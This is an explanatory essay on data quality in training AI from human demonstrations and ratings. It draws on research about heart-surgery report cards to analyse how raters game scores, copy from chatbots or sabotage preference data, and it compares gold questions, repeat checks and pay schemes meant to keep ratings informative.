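Both good and weak doctors make a mix of good and bad decisions, so a developer might do better to sort the decisions rather than the doctors. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for the treatment of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and diabetes. It looked for individual decisions that had an immediate bad effect when a better option was evident, whereas earlier methods had often judged every decision by whether the patient survived.

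They trained one model to imitate these bad decisions and another to imitate the remaining decisions while avoiding the bad ones. They mixed the two models' choices half and half to create a third, mediocre standard. They then inferred a scoring rule that ranked the three in the right order, and trained a final model to score highly on it. Because this model is trained to score highly instead of to copy, it can in principle improve on every doctor in the data.

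Perera and colleagues estimate that the final model would cut deaths from sepsis by 19.6% compared with the best rival method, and high blood sugar readings in diabetes by 12.2%. They calculated these figures from past records without treating any patients, so the real benefits could be much smaller. Judging a decision by what happens next also brings back the problem of case mix. Very sick patients may get worse straight after the right treatment, so doctors who take them on will have more decisions marked as bad.

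The approach is safer when a developer can check each decision against something other than the patient's progress. If a programmer's demonstrations come with tests, the developer can delete the programs that fail and keep the rest, whoever wrote them. This discards far fewer good examples than excluding every programmer with a below-average record.

### Which method suits which work

Selecting only the best demonstrators makes most sense when differences in skill are large and well measured, and when the best people can supply enough examples of every situation the model will handle. It is also the best protection against mistakes that most people share. Selection also suits tasks such as writing advertisements, where a developer wants variety and will run the model at a higher temperature. The model then produces the whole range of what it has learned, so removing weak examples directly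 improves the average quality of its output.

Pooling is the better default when scores are unreliable, when rare cases matter, or when people's mistakes are mostly slips that differ from person to person. It works best when the model can give the most common answer, which is possible for a diagnosis but not for a poem.

Weighting has stricter data requirements, because the developer has to know who produced each example and people's work has to overlap enough for a fair comparison. It is most promising when each person is strong in some areas and weak in others, since deleting anyone's work would lose something valuable. If everyone is about equally good, weighting adds complexity for little or no benefit.

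A developer who isn't sure which approach is better can compare three training runs: one on the best people's examples, one on an equally large random sample of everyone's, and one on everything. Comparing the first two shows how much selecting the best people helps, and comparing the last two shows how much adding more examples helps. The developer should score all three models on questions with independently checked answers, and report rare and common cases separately. Scoring them on how well they predict the average demonstrator's behaviour would favour the models trained on everyone.

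## How people change their behaviour once they are scored

Developers who copy the best experts, or give their work more weight, need records that stay informative after the experts learn how developers use them. Someone who knows that a score matters can raise it by working better, taking easier cases or changing what goes into the record. Almost all the modern research on how published scores affect doctors' choice of patients comes from heart surgery and cardiology.

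### The heart-surgery report cards

In 1989, New York began collecting data on bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked heart arteries. According to *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume*, the newspaper Newsday sued the state for the death rates of individual hospitals and surgeons, and after a settlement the state passed a law defining what it would publish. The state began publishing hospitals' results in December 1990 and surgeons' results soon afterwards. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These published scores are known as report cards.

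Both states adjusted for risk, so accepting a very sick patient also raises a surgeon's expected number of deaths and in principle doesn't hurt the surgeon's score. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons may still turn such patients away.

Surgeons know things about their patients that aren't in the database. Suppose the model predicts an 11% risk of death for a group of patients, but the surgeon can tell that half of them have a 6% risk and the other half 16%. A surgeon of average skill who accepts only the first half will have an O/E ratio of about 6/11, or 0.55.

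Weak surgeons have another motive for avoiding sick patients, which doesn't depend on private information. If skill matters most for the sickest patients, good and weak surgeons will have similar results with healthy ones. For example, a good surgeon might lose 1.0% of healthy patients and 8% of sick ones, and a weak surgeon 1.2% and 16%. The expected gap between them would be 0.2 deaths after 100 operations on healthy patients, which is too small for a report card to detect, and eight deaths after 100 operations on sick patients.

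Even a surgeon with neither motive may fear bad luck. Surgeon Y, for example, had four deaths when three were expected, a ratio of 1.33. If Y accepts one more patient with an 11% risk of death, the ratio falls to 1.29 if the patient lives and rises to 1.61 if the patient dies. The average of the two, weighted by probability, is 1.32, so the adjustment treats Y fairly. But a surgeon who dreads being at the bottom of the ranking will care more about the large rise than the small improvement. The problem is worse when scores are based on few patients.

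### What happened to heart-attack patients

A study of only the patients who had surgery misses those whom surgeons turned away. Dranove and colleagues therefore used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme, to follow about 1.77 million older Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. People who have a heart attack usually go straight to a hospital, so surgeons can't select who is in this group, although they can select whom to operate on.

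The researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards appeared with the change in other states over the same years. This removes national trends, such as the spread of bypass surgery to healthier people. They measured how ill patients already were by hospital spending on them in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending rose by 8.5% among heart-attack patients in the two report-card states and by 9.4% elsewhere, so the groups at risk changed in much the same way. Among bypass patients, it barely changed in other states but fell by 7.0% in the report-card states, where surgeons had moved towards healthier patients.

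The table below shows the estimated effects on treatment and health in the year after a heart attack. Dranove and colleagues weren't sure when New York's report cards began to have an effect, so they ran the analysis twice, first with a starting date of 1991 and then with 1993. Each cell gives both results. "Sicker" patients are the 29% who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack.

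| Change in percentage points | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +0.81, +1.39 | +0.16, −0.13 |
| Had angioplasty (widening an artery with a balloon) | −1.73, −0.96 | −1.50, −1.72 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.20, −0.18 | +2.07, +2.12 |
| Returned to hospital with another heart attack | −0.15, −0.11 | +0.40, +0.41 |
| Died | +0.37, +0.13 | +0.35, +0.82 |

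The share of heart-attack patients who had bypass surgery rose by 0.60 or 0.91 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase went to healthier patients, who gained little from it. Readmission for heart failure rose about 2.3 percentage points more among sicker patients than among healthier ones, a large difference given that the rate for all heart-attack patients was 9.4%. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because the rise among sicker patients was statistically significant only with the 1993 starting date.

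The report cards also improved the matching of patients to hospitals, as a health service would want. Heart-attack patients within each hospital became more alike, and teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treated as a rough proxy for good ones, took on sicker patients. This fits the earlier finding that New York's sicker bypass patients tended to have better surgeons. The researchers still concluded that the report cards did harm on balance, at least in the short run.

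How scoring led to harm is the least certain part of this account. Sicker patients had about as many bypass operations as before. Their angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, but their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.1. Missed angioplasties couldn't account for the whole rise, even if every patient who missed one had come back with heart failure. Delays may explain some of the rest, because fewer of these patients had their arteries examined within a day of arriving. Dranove and colleagues suspect that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment of sick patients, including procedures that these report cards didn't cover, but they can't show this directly from their data.

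Critics have also objected to measuring illness by the previous year's hospital spending, which *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) calls idiosyncratic. More than two-thirds of the heart-attack patients had no such spending, so the measure can't distinguish a frail person who had stayed out of hospital from a fit one. This matters less because the comparison is between states, and the measure was equally crude in all of them.

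### The evidence that report cards saved lives

Hannan and colleagues, who helped build New York's system, reported in 1994 that it had worked very well. They found that the risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41% in three years, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). Good, middling and poor performers all improved.

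The statistical critique *Cardiac surgery report cards* points out that deaths were also falling in states without report cards. Peterson and colleagues (1998) allowed for this by comparing New York with the rest of the country. According to California Healthline's summary, *CARDIAC CARE*, they found that deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationwide. If surgeons had been turning many people away, more New Yorkers should have gone to other states for surgery, but the share who did so fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* reports a similar result for a later period, 1994 to 1999, when New Jersey was the only region to start a programme and the only one whose death rate improved significantly.

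Dranove and colleagues reply that these death rates count only people who had surgery. Suppose 400 healthy patients and 100 sick ones need a bypass. Surgery kills 1% of the healthy patients and 10% of the sick ones, and 20% of sick patients die without it.

| | Surgeons accept everyone | Surgeons turn away 50 sick patients |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 500 | 450 |
| Deaths after surgery | 14 | 9 |
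| Death rate after surgery | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Deaths among those turned away | 0 | 10 |
| All deaths | 14 | 19 |

The published death rate improves by more than a quarter even though five more people die. Risk adjustment would correct the published rate if the records showed which patients were sick, but not if only the surgeons knew.

To test this explanation, Dranove and colleagues applied the usual method to their own data, looking only at bypass patients. Deaths within a year of surgery appeared to fall by 1.0 to 1.2 points, roughly as in the favourable studies. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to healthier patients, but surgery could also have become safer, and their comparison doesn't measure how much each contributed.

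Average results can also improve because weak performers leave. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* found that surgeons whose patients had the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or stop practising after each report card came out. Patients were then safer on average even if no remaining surgeon had improved.

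### How common avoidance is

In one survey that Shahian and colleagues review, 67% of New York heart surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year because of the possible effect on their rating. They were more willing to repair a torn aorta in a patient at similar risk, because the state didn't publish results for that operation. In Pennsylvania, 63% of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on very sick patients. These answers show that some surgeons avoided high-risk patients, but a surgeon who refuses one patient a year hardly changes a state's statistics.

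The evidence that surgeons avoid high-risk bypass patients once results are published is mixed. Between 1990 and 1992, the number of New York bypass patients with a predicted risk above 7.5% grew by 73%, from 804 to 1,391, while the number of low-risk patients grew by only 11%. In north-west England, patients' average predicted risk rose from 3.0% to 3.5% over the years when hospitals and surgeons began publishing results. California's overall predicted risk stayed level, though hospitals with unusually high death rates took on healthier patients after the state's report cards came out. Shahian and colleagues conclude that the evidence of avoidance is much stronger for angioplasty than for bypass surgery.

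One of the angioplasty studies they review, by Waldo and colleagues, shows the same pattern as the worked example above. From 2005 to 2011, heart-attack patients in Massachusetts and New York, which published results, had about 19% lower odds of getting an angioplasty than patients in six north-eastern states that didn't. Among patients who got one, the odds of dying in hospital were 29% lower in the states that published, but among all heart-attack patients the odds of dying were 21% higher there. Looking only at treated patients would have suggested that heart-attack patients fared better in those states. However, the states differ in other ways, and Joynt and colleagues also found fewer angioplasties in states that published results, but similar overall death rates.

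Changes over time within a single state make other explanations less likely. Massachusetts began publishing angioplasty results in 2003. By 2005, the share of angioplasty patients in shock had fallen from 2.28% to 1.29%. The state then added a category for desperate cases, such as patients in a coma, so that doctors were no longer judged as if these patients should survive. By 2007 the share in shock had risen to 1.7%. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) interprets the rise as a sign that doctors had become more willing to accept these patients.

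Doctors may have feared the scores more than they needed to. In New York's data for 1990–1992, 15.88% of high-risk bypass patients died, compared with 1.96% of the others, but after risk adjustment the rates were almost identical, at 2.94% and 3.02%. So on average, high-risk patients didn't hurt a surgeon's score. But people act on what they believe about a score, and 85% of New York's angioplasty specialists told researchers that the adjustment didn't protect them enough. Doctors could also still fear bad luck, even if the adjustment was right on average.

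### Changing the record instead of the work

A surgeon can improve an O/E ratio without turning anyone away, because hospitals supply the facts from which the state calculates expected deaths. Green and Wintfeld looked at how often New York's hospitals recorded various risk factors as the programme began. Shahian and colleagues give their figures:

| Risk factor | Share of bypass patients, 1989 | Share of bypass patients, 1991 |
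|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weakly pumping heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

It is hard to believe that kidney failure became seven times as common among bypass patients in two years. Green and Wintfeld suggested that some hospitals were exaggerating. Chassin and colleagues, who defended the programme, replied that the state had changed several definitions, that hospitals had recorded too few risk factors in 1989, and that the rates later levelled off. These explanations may all be partly true, and the totals don't show how much of the increase was exaggeration and how much was more complete recording. This also weakens the evidence against avoidance, because some of the 73% growth in high-risk patients may only reflect hospitals recording more illness in the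 same kind of patient.

Small changes to patient records have large effects on a surgeon's score. Surgeon Y had 190 low-risk patients, each adding 0.01 to expected deaths, and 10 high-risk patients, each adding 0.11. If Y records 20 of the low-risk patients as high-risk, expected deaths rise from 3 to 5. Y had four actual deaths, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths falls from 1.33 to 0.8. This is the same ratio as Surgeon X, who really did better than average.

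Exaggeration also hurts people who report honestly. Suppose every surgeon in the state except X records a tenth of their low-risk patients as high-risk. Healthier people now dilute the high-risk group, and its death rate falls from 11% to about 8.1%. When the state refits its model, it predicts fewer deaths among X's 80 truly high-risk patients, so X's expected deaths drop from 10 to 7.7. X's ratio of actual to expected deaths rises from 0.80 to 1.04, though X's surgery and records haven't changed. This gives honest surgeons a reason to exaggerate too.

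Later audits provide firmer evidence that records can be wrong in the doctor's favour. Experts in Massachusetts checked the 128 angioplasty cases that hospitals had placed in the new category for desperate patients in 2009, and accepted only 91. Some of the other 37 may have been honest mistakes, but each would have raised the hospital's expected deaths. In New York, Hannan and colleagues found hospitals that had left out some patients who died.

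### The same behaviour among AI raters

Raters may have stronger reasons than surgeons to protect their scores. Surgeons reacted to New York's report cards even though the cards did little to redirect patients, and 62% of the cardiologists who answered one survey said the scores had no effect on their referrals. A rater with a low score can lose the next batch of work, and seldom has a professional reputation to fall back on. When raters skip prompts to protect their scores, no patient goes untreated, but the developer gets the least feedback on the prompts that people find hardest.

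| Behaviour | In medicine | Among raters |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hard cases | Good evidence for angioplasty, mixed for bypass surgery | Expected where raters can skip or choose tasks |
| Exaggerating difficulty | Likely, though changed definitions explain part of it | Expected where raters' own labels affect their scores |
| Hiding failures | Auditors found missing deaths | Expected where raters can discard finished work |
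| Passing the check without doing the work | A common worry, with less direct evidence | Contractors have lost work for using AI |
| Deliberately giving bad answers | No counterpart in the report-card research | One anonymous contractor admits it |

Many raters can avoid hard work, since developers such as OpenAI have let them skip some items, but this isn't evidence that they skip items to protect their scores. Dranove and colleagues' three reasons for avoiding hard cases would all apply to a rater whose score is adjusted for difficulty. A rater can read a prompt before deciding whether to skip it, and so knows more about it than its tags record. A weak rater will look nearly as good as a strong one on easy comparisons. And a rater close to a cut-off has more to lose from one unlucky mistake than to gain from one extra success.

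Exaggerating difficulty would work as well for a rater as for Surgeon Y. Rater A made 12 errors against 9.6 expected, a ratio of 1.25. If A could get 20 easy items tagged as hard, the expected errors would rise to 15.2 and the ratio would fall to 0.79. That is better than the 0.91 of Rater B, who is more accurate on both kinds of item. Exaggeration becomes likely only when difficulty labels affect scores, and the labels that OpenAI and Meta have collected from the people doing the work had no known effect on anyone's score.

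A rater who recognises the gold questions can answer them carefully and click through everything else. If a tenth of the items are gold questions and every item has two possible answers, a rater who gets 95% of the gold questions right and guesses on the rest will be about 55% accurate overall. When raters are scored on agreement with each other, they can raise their scores by giving the answer they expect others to give. Suppose a pharmacist sees that a dose is unsafe but expects 70% of colleagues to call it safe. If that estimate is right, calling the dose safe will match a randomly chosen colleague 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the correct answer.

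### Raters who use AI

The best-documented shortcut is to let an AI model do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two contractors said that companies had removed people for using AI. One of them had used it, and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

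Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast completion. They are told not to use AI-detection tools, because these are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of one clue. They are also told not to explain their suspicions to the people they suspect, because people who know the signs can hide them. This makes it hard for someone wrongly suspected to answer the charge.

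Wrong suspicions could be common even with careful reviewers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers catch 70% of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the other 900. They would flag 70 AI users and 45 other people, so nearly two in five of those flagged would be innocent.

The number of people removed for using AI isn't enough to tell how many use it. One contractor told Cox that "tons" had been caught "in a group of thousands", which could mean 1% or 10% and doesn't count anyone who wasn't caught. The true rate probably also varies with the task, because pasting a written critique from a chatbot saves far more effort than asking it to choose between two short replies.

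Ordinary accuracy scores won't reveal that a rater is copying answers from an AI model, and may reward it. A model can now answer many gold questions better than the rater can, so copying may raise the rater's ranking. The copied answer may even be right when the developer wants a fact, such as a maximum dose, but when the developer wants to know what people find offensive, even a sensible-sounding copied answer is useless because it isn't any person's opinion.

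AI use also makes raters' errors less independent, so methods that infer accuracy from agreement become less reliable. Five raters who are each right 85% of the time, and err independently, produce a correct majority 97% of the time. If three of them copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is also right 85% of the time, those three answers always form the majority, which is then right only 85% of the time. Because the three always agree, an annotator-reliability model would rate them as the best of the five. If the chatbot is an earlier version of the model being trained, the training data will include that version's preferences labelled as human feedback.

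It isn't clear how much scoring contributes to raters' use of AI. The contractor who admitted using it said they needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the work, which sounds more like boredom than fear of a low score. Time limits may matter too, because a rater who can't meet both speed and quality targets has a reason to ask a chatbot for help.

### Deliberate sabotage

Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox they had tried to sabotage the training by choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. This is one anonymous account, so it shows that sabotage is possible but is little evidence of how common it is. The contractor was also trying to make the model worse rather than to look better, so this isn't a response to scoring in the way that turning away a patient is.

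The contractor doubted it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. Suppose honest raters choose the better of two responses 80% of the time. If 10% of raters choose at random, the better response wins 77% of comparisons. If that 10% instead always choose the response they think is worse, the better response wins 74%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.21 in the first case and to 1.05 in the second. The reward model still learns which response is better, but deliberate sabotage by one rater in ten removes about a quarter of the gap.

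On a closer comparison, where honest raters choose the better response only 55% of the time, the same saboteurs lower its share of the votes to 54%. That removes about a fifth of a much smaller lead, and the developer needs over 50% more comparisons to be equally sure which response is better. Someone who always picks the worse response is fairly easy to find because they disagree with everyone else, and Crowd-BT could even reverse their votes and use them as evidence. A rater who sabotages only the hard comparisons would be much harder to distinguish from one who finds them difficult.

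## Checking and paying raters so that scores stay informative

Raters will always have some reason to look better than they are. A developer can respond with checks that are hard to pass without doing the work, and with pay that makes the work worth doing. Four kinds of check are common.

| Check | Cost | What it detects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Someone has to write and verify the answers | Guessing, and ignorance of the facts tested | Raters recognise them, or they are too easy |
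| Expert re-review | Many hours of expert time | Factual errors and misread instructions | The expert may only have different preferences |
| Repeating a question to the same rater | One extra answer per check | Guessing and unstable opinions | Consistent mistakes pass |
| Comparison with peers | Several raters per item | People who differ from the rest | Shared mistakes pass and minority views fail |

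### Gold questions

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. A rater who judges 1,000 items would get about 32, which is plenty to expose someone who guesses but too few to rank competent people. If raters average 80% and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, a score based on 32 questions has a reliability of only 0.33. Some projects use more gold questions, such as the tasks described in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), where 5–10% of the questions were hidden checks.

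Good gold questions are expensive, and a small pool becomes less useful as workers see the same questions again and flag them. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a cheaper kind, "programmatic gold", which developers generate from answers they have already collected and know to be correct.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend checking raters with a few tens to a hundred questions that have near-certain answers and the same format as ordinary work. To find candidates, they pick the pairs of responses on which a reward model is most confident, and they suggest that experts then review the list. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model matched the human choice for over 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

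They also tested whether disguising the checks matters, using 90 annotators from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Some checks looked like ordinary comparisons but had clear answers. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who passed every check did better on the rest of the work than people who failed at least one, and this gap was larger for the disguised checks.

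This method's weakness is that it finds easy questions. The reward model will probably misjudge a polished falsehood that fools most people, so a question about it will either be missing from the list or be listed with the wrong answer.

### Why an expert's disagreement can mean little

Expert re-review seems the most trustworthy check, but it works badly when careful people can prefer different responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why with a simple model. A rater reads an item properly with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks one of the two responses at random. The developer wants to estimate $\eta$. Let $p$ be the chance that a careful rater prefers the first response and $p_e$ the chance that the expert does. Then

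$$P(\text{rater and expert agree}) = \frac{1+\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar{c} = \text{average of } 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

Suppose careful people, including the expert, split 70–30 on every item. Then $\bar{c}$ is 0.16, so a rater who reads everything agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who reads nothing agrees 50%. The expert therefore disagrees with a diligent rater almost as often as with a lazy one.

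Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some items twice. Careful people sometimes change their minds, so the model lets a careful rater's second answer be random with probability $\delta$:

$$P(\text{both answers match}) = \frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

Other people's preferences don't appear in this formula, so a rater with unusual tastes can still get a perfect score.

The table below applies the two formulas. The last column gives roughly how many checks a developer needs to distinguish a rater who reads every item from one who reads 80% of them, with the chance of failing the first rater and the chance of passing the second adding up to 10%.

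| Check | Match rate, reads everything | Match rate, reads 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, careful people split 70–30 | 58% | 56.4% | Over 10,000 |
| Expert, careful people split 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 190 |
| Repeat, $\delta = 0.02$ | 99% | 89.2% | About 50 |
| Repeat, $\delta = 0.64$ | 68% | 64.4% | About 1,900 |

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with four existing preference datasets. On three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), even the best conceivable test based on expert review would need 100 to 500 items per rater. On the fourth, Skywork, it would need far fewer, because most pairs have a clear winner. A real test would need more items than these figures suggest, because the best conceivable test uses the exact split of opinion on every item, which no expert knows. If each rater judges 1,000 pairs a week, experts would have to recheck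 a few hundred of them, which removes much of the benefit of using other raters. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* reports paying its expert annotators $30 an hour. If each check took three minutes, 300 checks at that rate would cost $450 per rater per week.

Repeat questions outperformed this ideal expert test over a wide range of sample sizes, most clearly on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs are close calls. But the raters were simulated. Only the preferences came from the datasets, and GPT-4 generated UltraFeedback's.

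*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) provides some independent support for the idea that careful people disagree persistently. In its case study, disagreement came largely from stable tendencies of individual annotators, and certain pairs consistently agreed or clashed. An expert who clashes with a rater in this way will keep marking that rater down, however carefully the rater works.

### How consistent people really are

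The case for repeat questions depends on $\delta$ being small. Liu and colleagues used 0.02 in their main payment simulations, which means that a fully careful rater's two answers match 99% of the time. Real people can be much less consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time overall. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The scale also allowed ties, and switching to a tie seems to have counted as a change, so a forced choice might have given a higher rate of agreement.

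If those ten people read everything, a match rate of 68% implies a $\delta$ of 0.64, and repeat questions lose most of their advantage, as the last row of the table shows. If $\delta$ was 0.02, they read only 37% of the items. The developer can't tell from the match rate which explanation is right. Repeating items on which most people have a strong preference helps, though expert review also works better on those items.

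Another weakness of the formula is that it treats a rater who read an item the first time as certain to read it the second time. If the rater instead has an independent 80% chance of reading an item each time, they will read only 64% of items both times, and the developer will underestimate their attention as 64%.

A developer should also swap the order of the two responses when repeating a question, because a rater who always clicks the left-hand response will pass every exact repeat but fail every swapped one. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used swapped repeats with annotators who rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. The annotators gave exactly the same rating in 16, 18 or 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the kind of similarity. They gave the expected top score in 46 of 48 obvious checks, where the two responses were identical. Passing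 easy checks is therefore weak evidence that a rater's harder judgments are stable.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggests a way to check a rater's consistency without repeating a question. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. But random answers to these three questions satisfy this rule 75% of the time, while random answers to a repeated question match 50% of the time, so each check is less informative than a repeat. The paper presents the theory and leaves testing to future work.

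### Consistent and wrong

A tax adviser who misremembers a threshold will probably give the same wrong answer twice, and so get an excellent score on repeat questions. Repeat questions also don't reveal misunderstandings of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent while measuring something the developer didn't ask about. They recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups of raters apply the criteria differently.

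Comparing raters with each other doesn't solve this, because many people can misread an instruction in the same way. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with 10 people who had worked on annotation projects. It distinguishes five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility (the item can't be labelled correctly), subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Retraining or replacing a rater may fix errors, but an ambiguous instruction will confuse the replacement too. Gold questions don't reliably reveal the problem either, because their answers often come from experts who may have misread the same instruction.

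Peer comparison also needs more overlap than many projects have. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset about car features in adverts, researchers compared 44 annotator identities with a language model and, where possible, with other annotators. They had decided in advance to flag only those who did badly on both comparisons, but so few annotators had labelled the same records that this rule flagged nobody. The researchers then removed two annotators based only on the comparison with the language model. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. People had to review all 30 records from the two to confirm that they had misread the task.

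### A bonus or a rate per check

The developer also has to decide how a score affects pay. Liu and colleagues compare a threshold scheme, which pays a bonus to anyone who passes enough checks, with a linear scheme, which pays in proportion to the share of checks passed.

Suppose a rater passes each check 92% of the time and faces 50 checks. If the developer pays a $20 bonus for at least 45 passes, the rater will miss the whole bonus through bad luck about 21% of the time. If the developer pays 40 cents per pass instead, the rater will earn $18.40 on average and nearly always between $17 and $20. Most people dislike risk, so the developer has to offer more under the threshold scheme to attract the same person. Raters who are safely above the threshold also have little reason to take more care, and can ease off until they risk missing it.

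Liu and colleagues measure how far each scheme falls short of an ideal in which the developer can see a rater's attention directly. With $n$ checks, the threshold scheme's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ and the linear scheme's in proportion to $1/n$, the fastest rate possible for any scheme.

| | 50 checks | 500 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ | 0.072 | 0.018 |
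| Linear: $1/n$ | 0.020 | 0.002 |

Making ten times as many checks cuts the linear shortfall to a tenth but the threshold shortfall only to a quarter. To convert these figures to money, each has to be multiplied by a constant that depends on how much raters dislike risk and effort, and on how informative each check is. These constants could make the real gap between the schemes at 50 checks larger or smaller than it appears in the table.

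They also determine whether more checks are worth buying. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the linear shortfall is about $0.0123/n$ and the ideal payoff to the developer is about 0.30. At 50 checks, the shortfall is under 0.1% of the payoff, so moving to 500 would gain practically nothing. That example uses the optimistic $\delta$ of 0.02. With a $\delta$ of 0.64, the shortfall would be about 45 times as large, or roughly 4% of the payoff at 50 checks and 0.4% at 500. The model ignores the cost of the checks, and nobody in the study received either kind of pay, so the results are a reason to try linear pay but not proof that it works better.

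### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Without an answer key, a developer might pay raters for agreeing with each other, but then careful raters can earn no more than careless ones. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's replies are safe. Careful raters judge both safe and dangerous replies correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two careful raters will agree on 82% of replies. Someone who labels everything "safe" without reading will also agree with a careful rater on 82% of replies.

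*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes scoring raters on their agreement with each other, minus the agreement expected by chance. Methods of this type are called peer prediction. Suppose a rater has called 20% of the other replies they rated dangerous, and a colleague has called 10% of a different set dangerous. By chance they would agree 74% of the time ($0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$). If they agree on a new reply, the rater earns 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 points, and if they disagree, the rater loses 0.74. The developer can add a fixed amount to keep pay above zero.

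The average pay in the example with 90% safe replies depends on what everyone does:

| What raters do | Agreement | Chance agreement | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge carefully | 82% | 70.5% | 0.115 |
| One judges carefully, the other always says "safe" | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Everyone always says "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Everyone judges carefully, then reports the opposite | 82% | 70.5% | 0.115 |
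| Everyone copies one chatbot that is as accurate as a careful rater | 100% | 70.5% | 0.295 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else works carefully and reports honestly, nobody gains by doing otherwise, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour in their model pays more. They assume that raters don't know who their colleagues are and so can't collude. In the last row, raters break the assumption of independent judgment without colluding, by consulting the same chatbot. They would earn over twice as much as honest raters for less work. Any visible rule that everyone follows, such as calling long replies dangerous, would have a similar effect.

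*Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) offers an alternative for tasks with objective answers, but not for matters of taste. It arranges workers in a hierarchy, where a supervisor at the top checks the layer below and the workers in each layer check the next one down. This way, a small amount of trusted labour is enough to cover many people.

### Designing the work around the checks

Making checks look like ordinary work has the most direct evidence, from the Prolific experiment, although that was one study of 90 people. Repeated items should also look like ordinary work, and should come long enough after the original that raters don't just remember their answer. Expert reviewers should choose their samples at random after the rater has finished.

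The evidence for assigning tasks to raters, instead of letting them choose, comes mainly from medicine, where some doctors avoided high-risk patients once the doctors' results became public. None of the rater studies described here includes a comparable trial. Tasks can still be assigned at random among only those people who are suited to the work.

Flat pay gives even honest raters a reason to avoid hard items. Suppose a rater takes two minutes on an easy item and passes 95% of checks, but takes five minutes on a hard item and passes 70%. At 40 cents per pass, the rater earns $11.40 an hour on easy items and $3.36 on hard ones. To equalize hourly pay, the developer would have to pay about $1.36 per pass on hard items, and someone other than the rater should decide which items are hard. This argument rests mostly on arithmetic. The closest evidence comes from Massachusetts, where doctors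 seemed more willing to treat desperate cases once the state scored those cases separately.

There is the least evidence for keeping scores used to train raters separate from scores that can get them dismissed. Companies often combine the two. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), which describes a project to label personal information in text, reports that managers used the same quality data to retrain annotators, remove them or give them more work. These annotators have a reason to hide confusion that training could fix, but nobody has measured how often they do. There is also a practical reason to use separate gold questions for training and testing. Raters learn most when they see the right answer and the reason for it, but a question can no longer test them once they have seen its answer.

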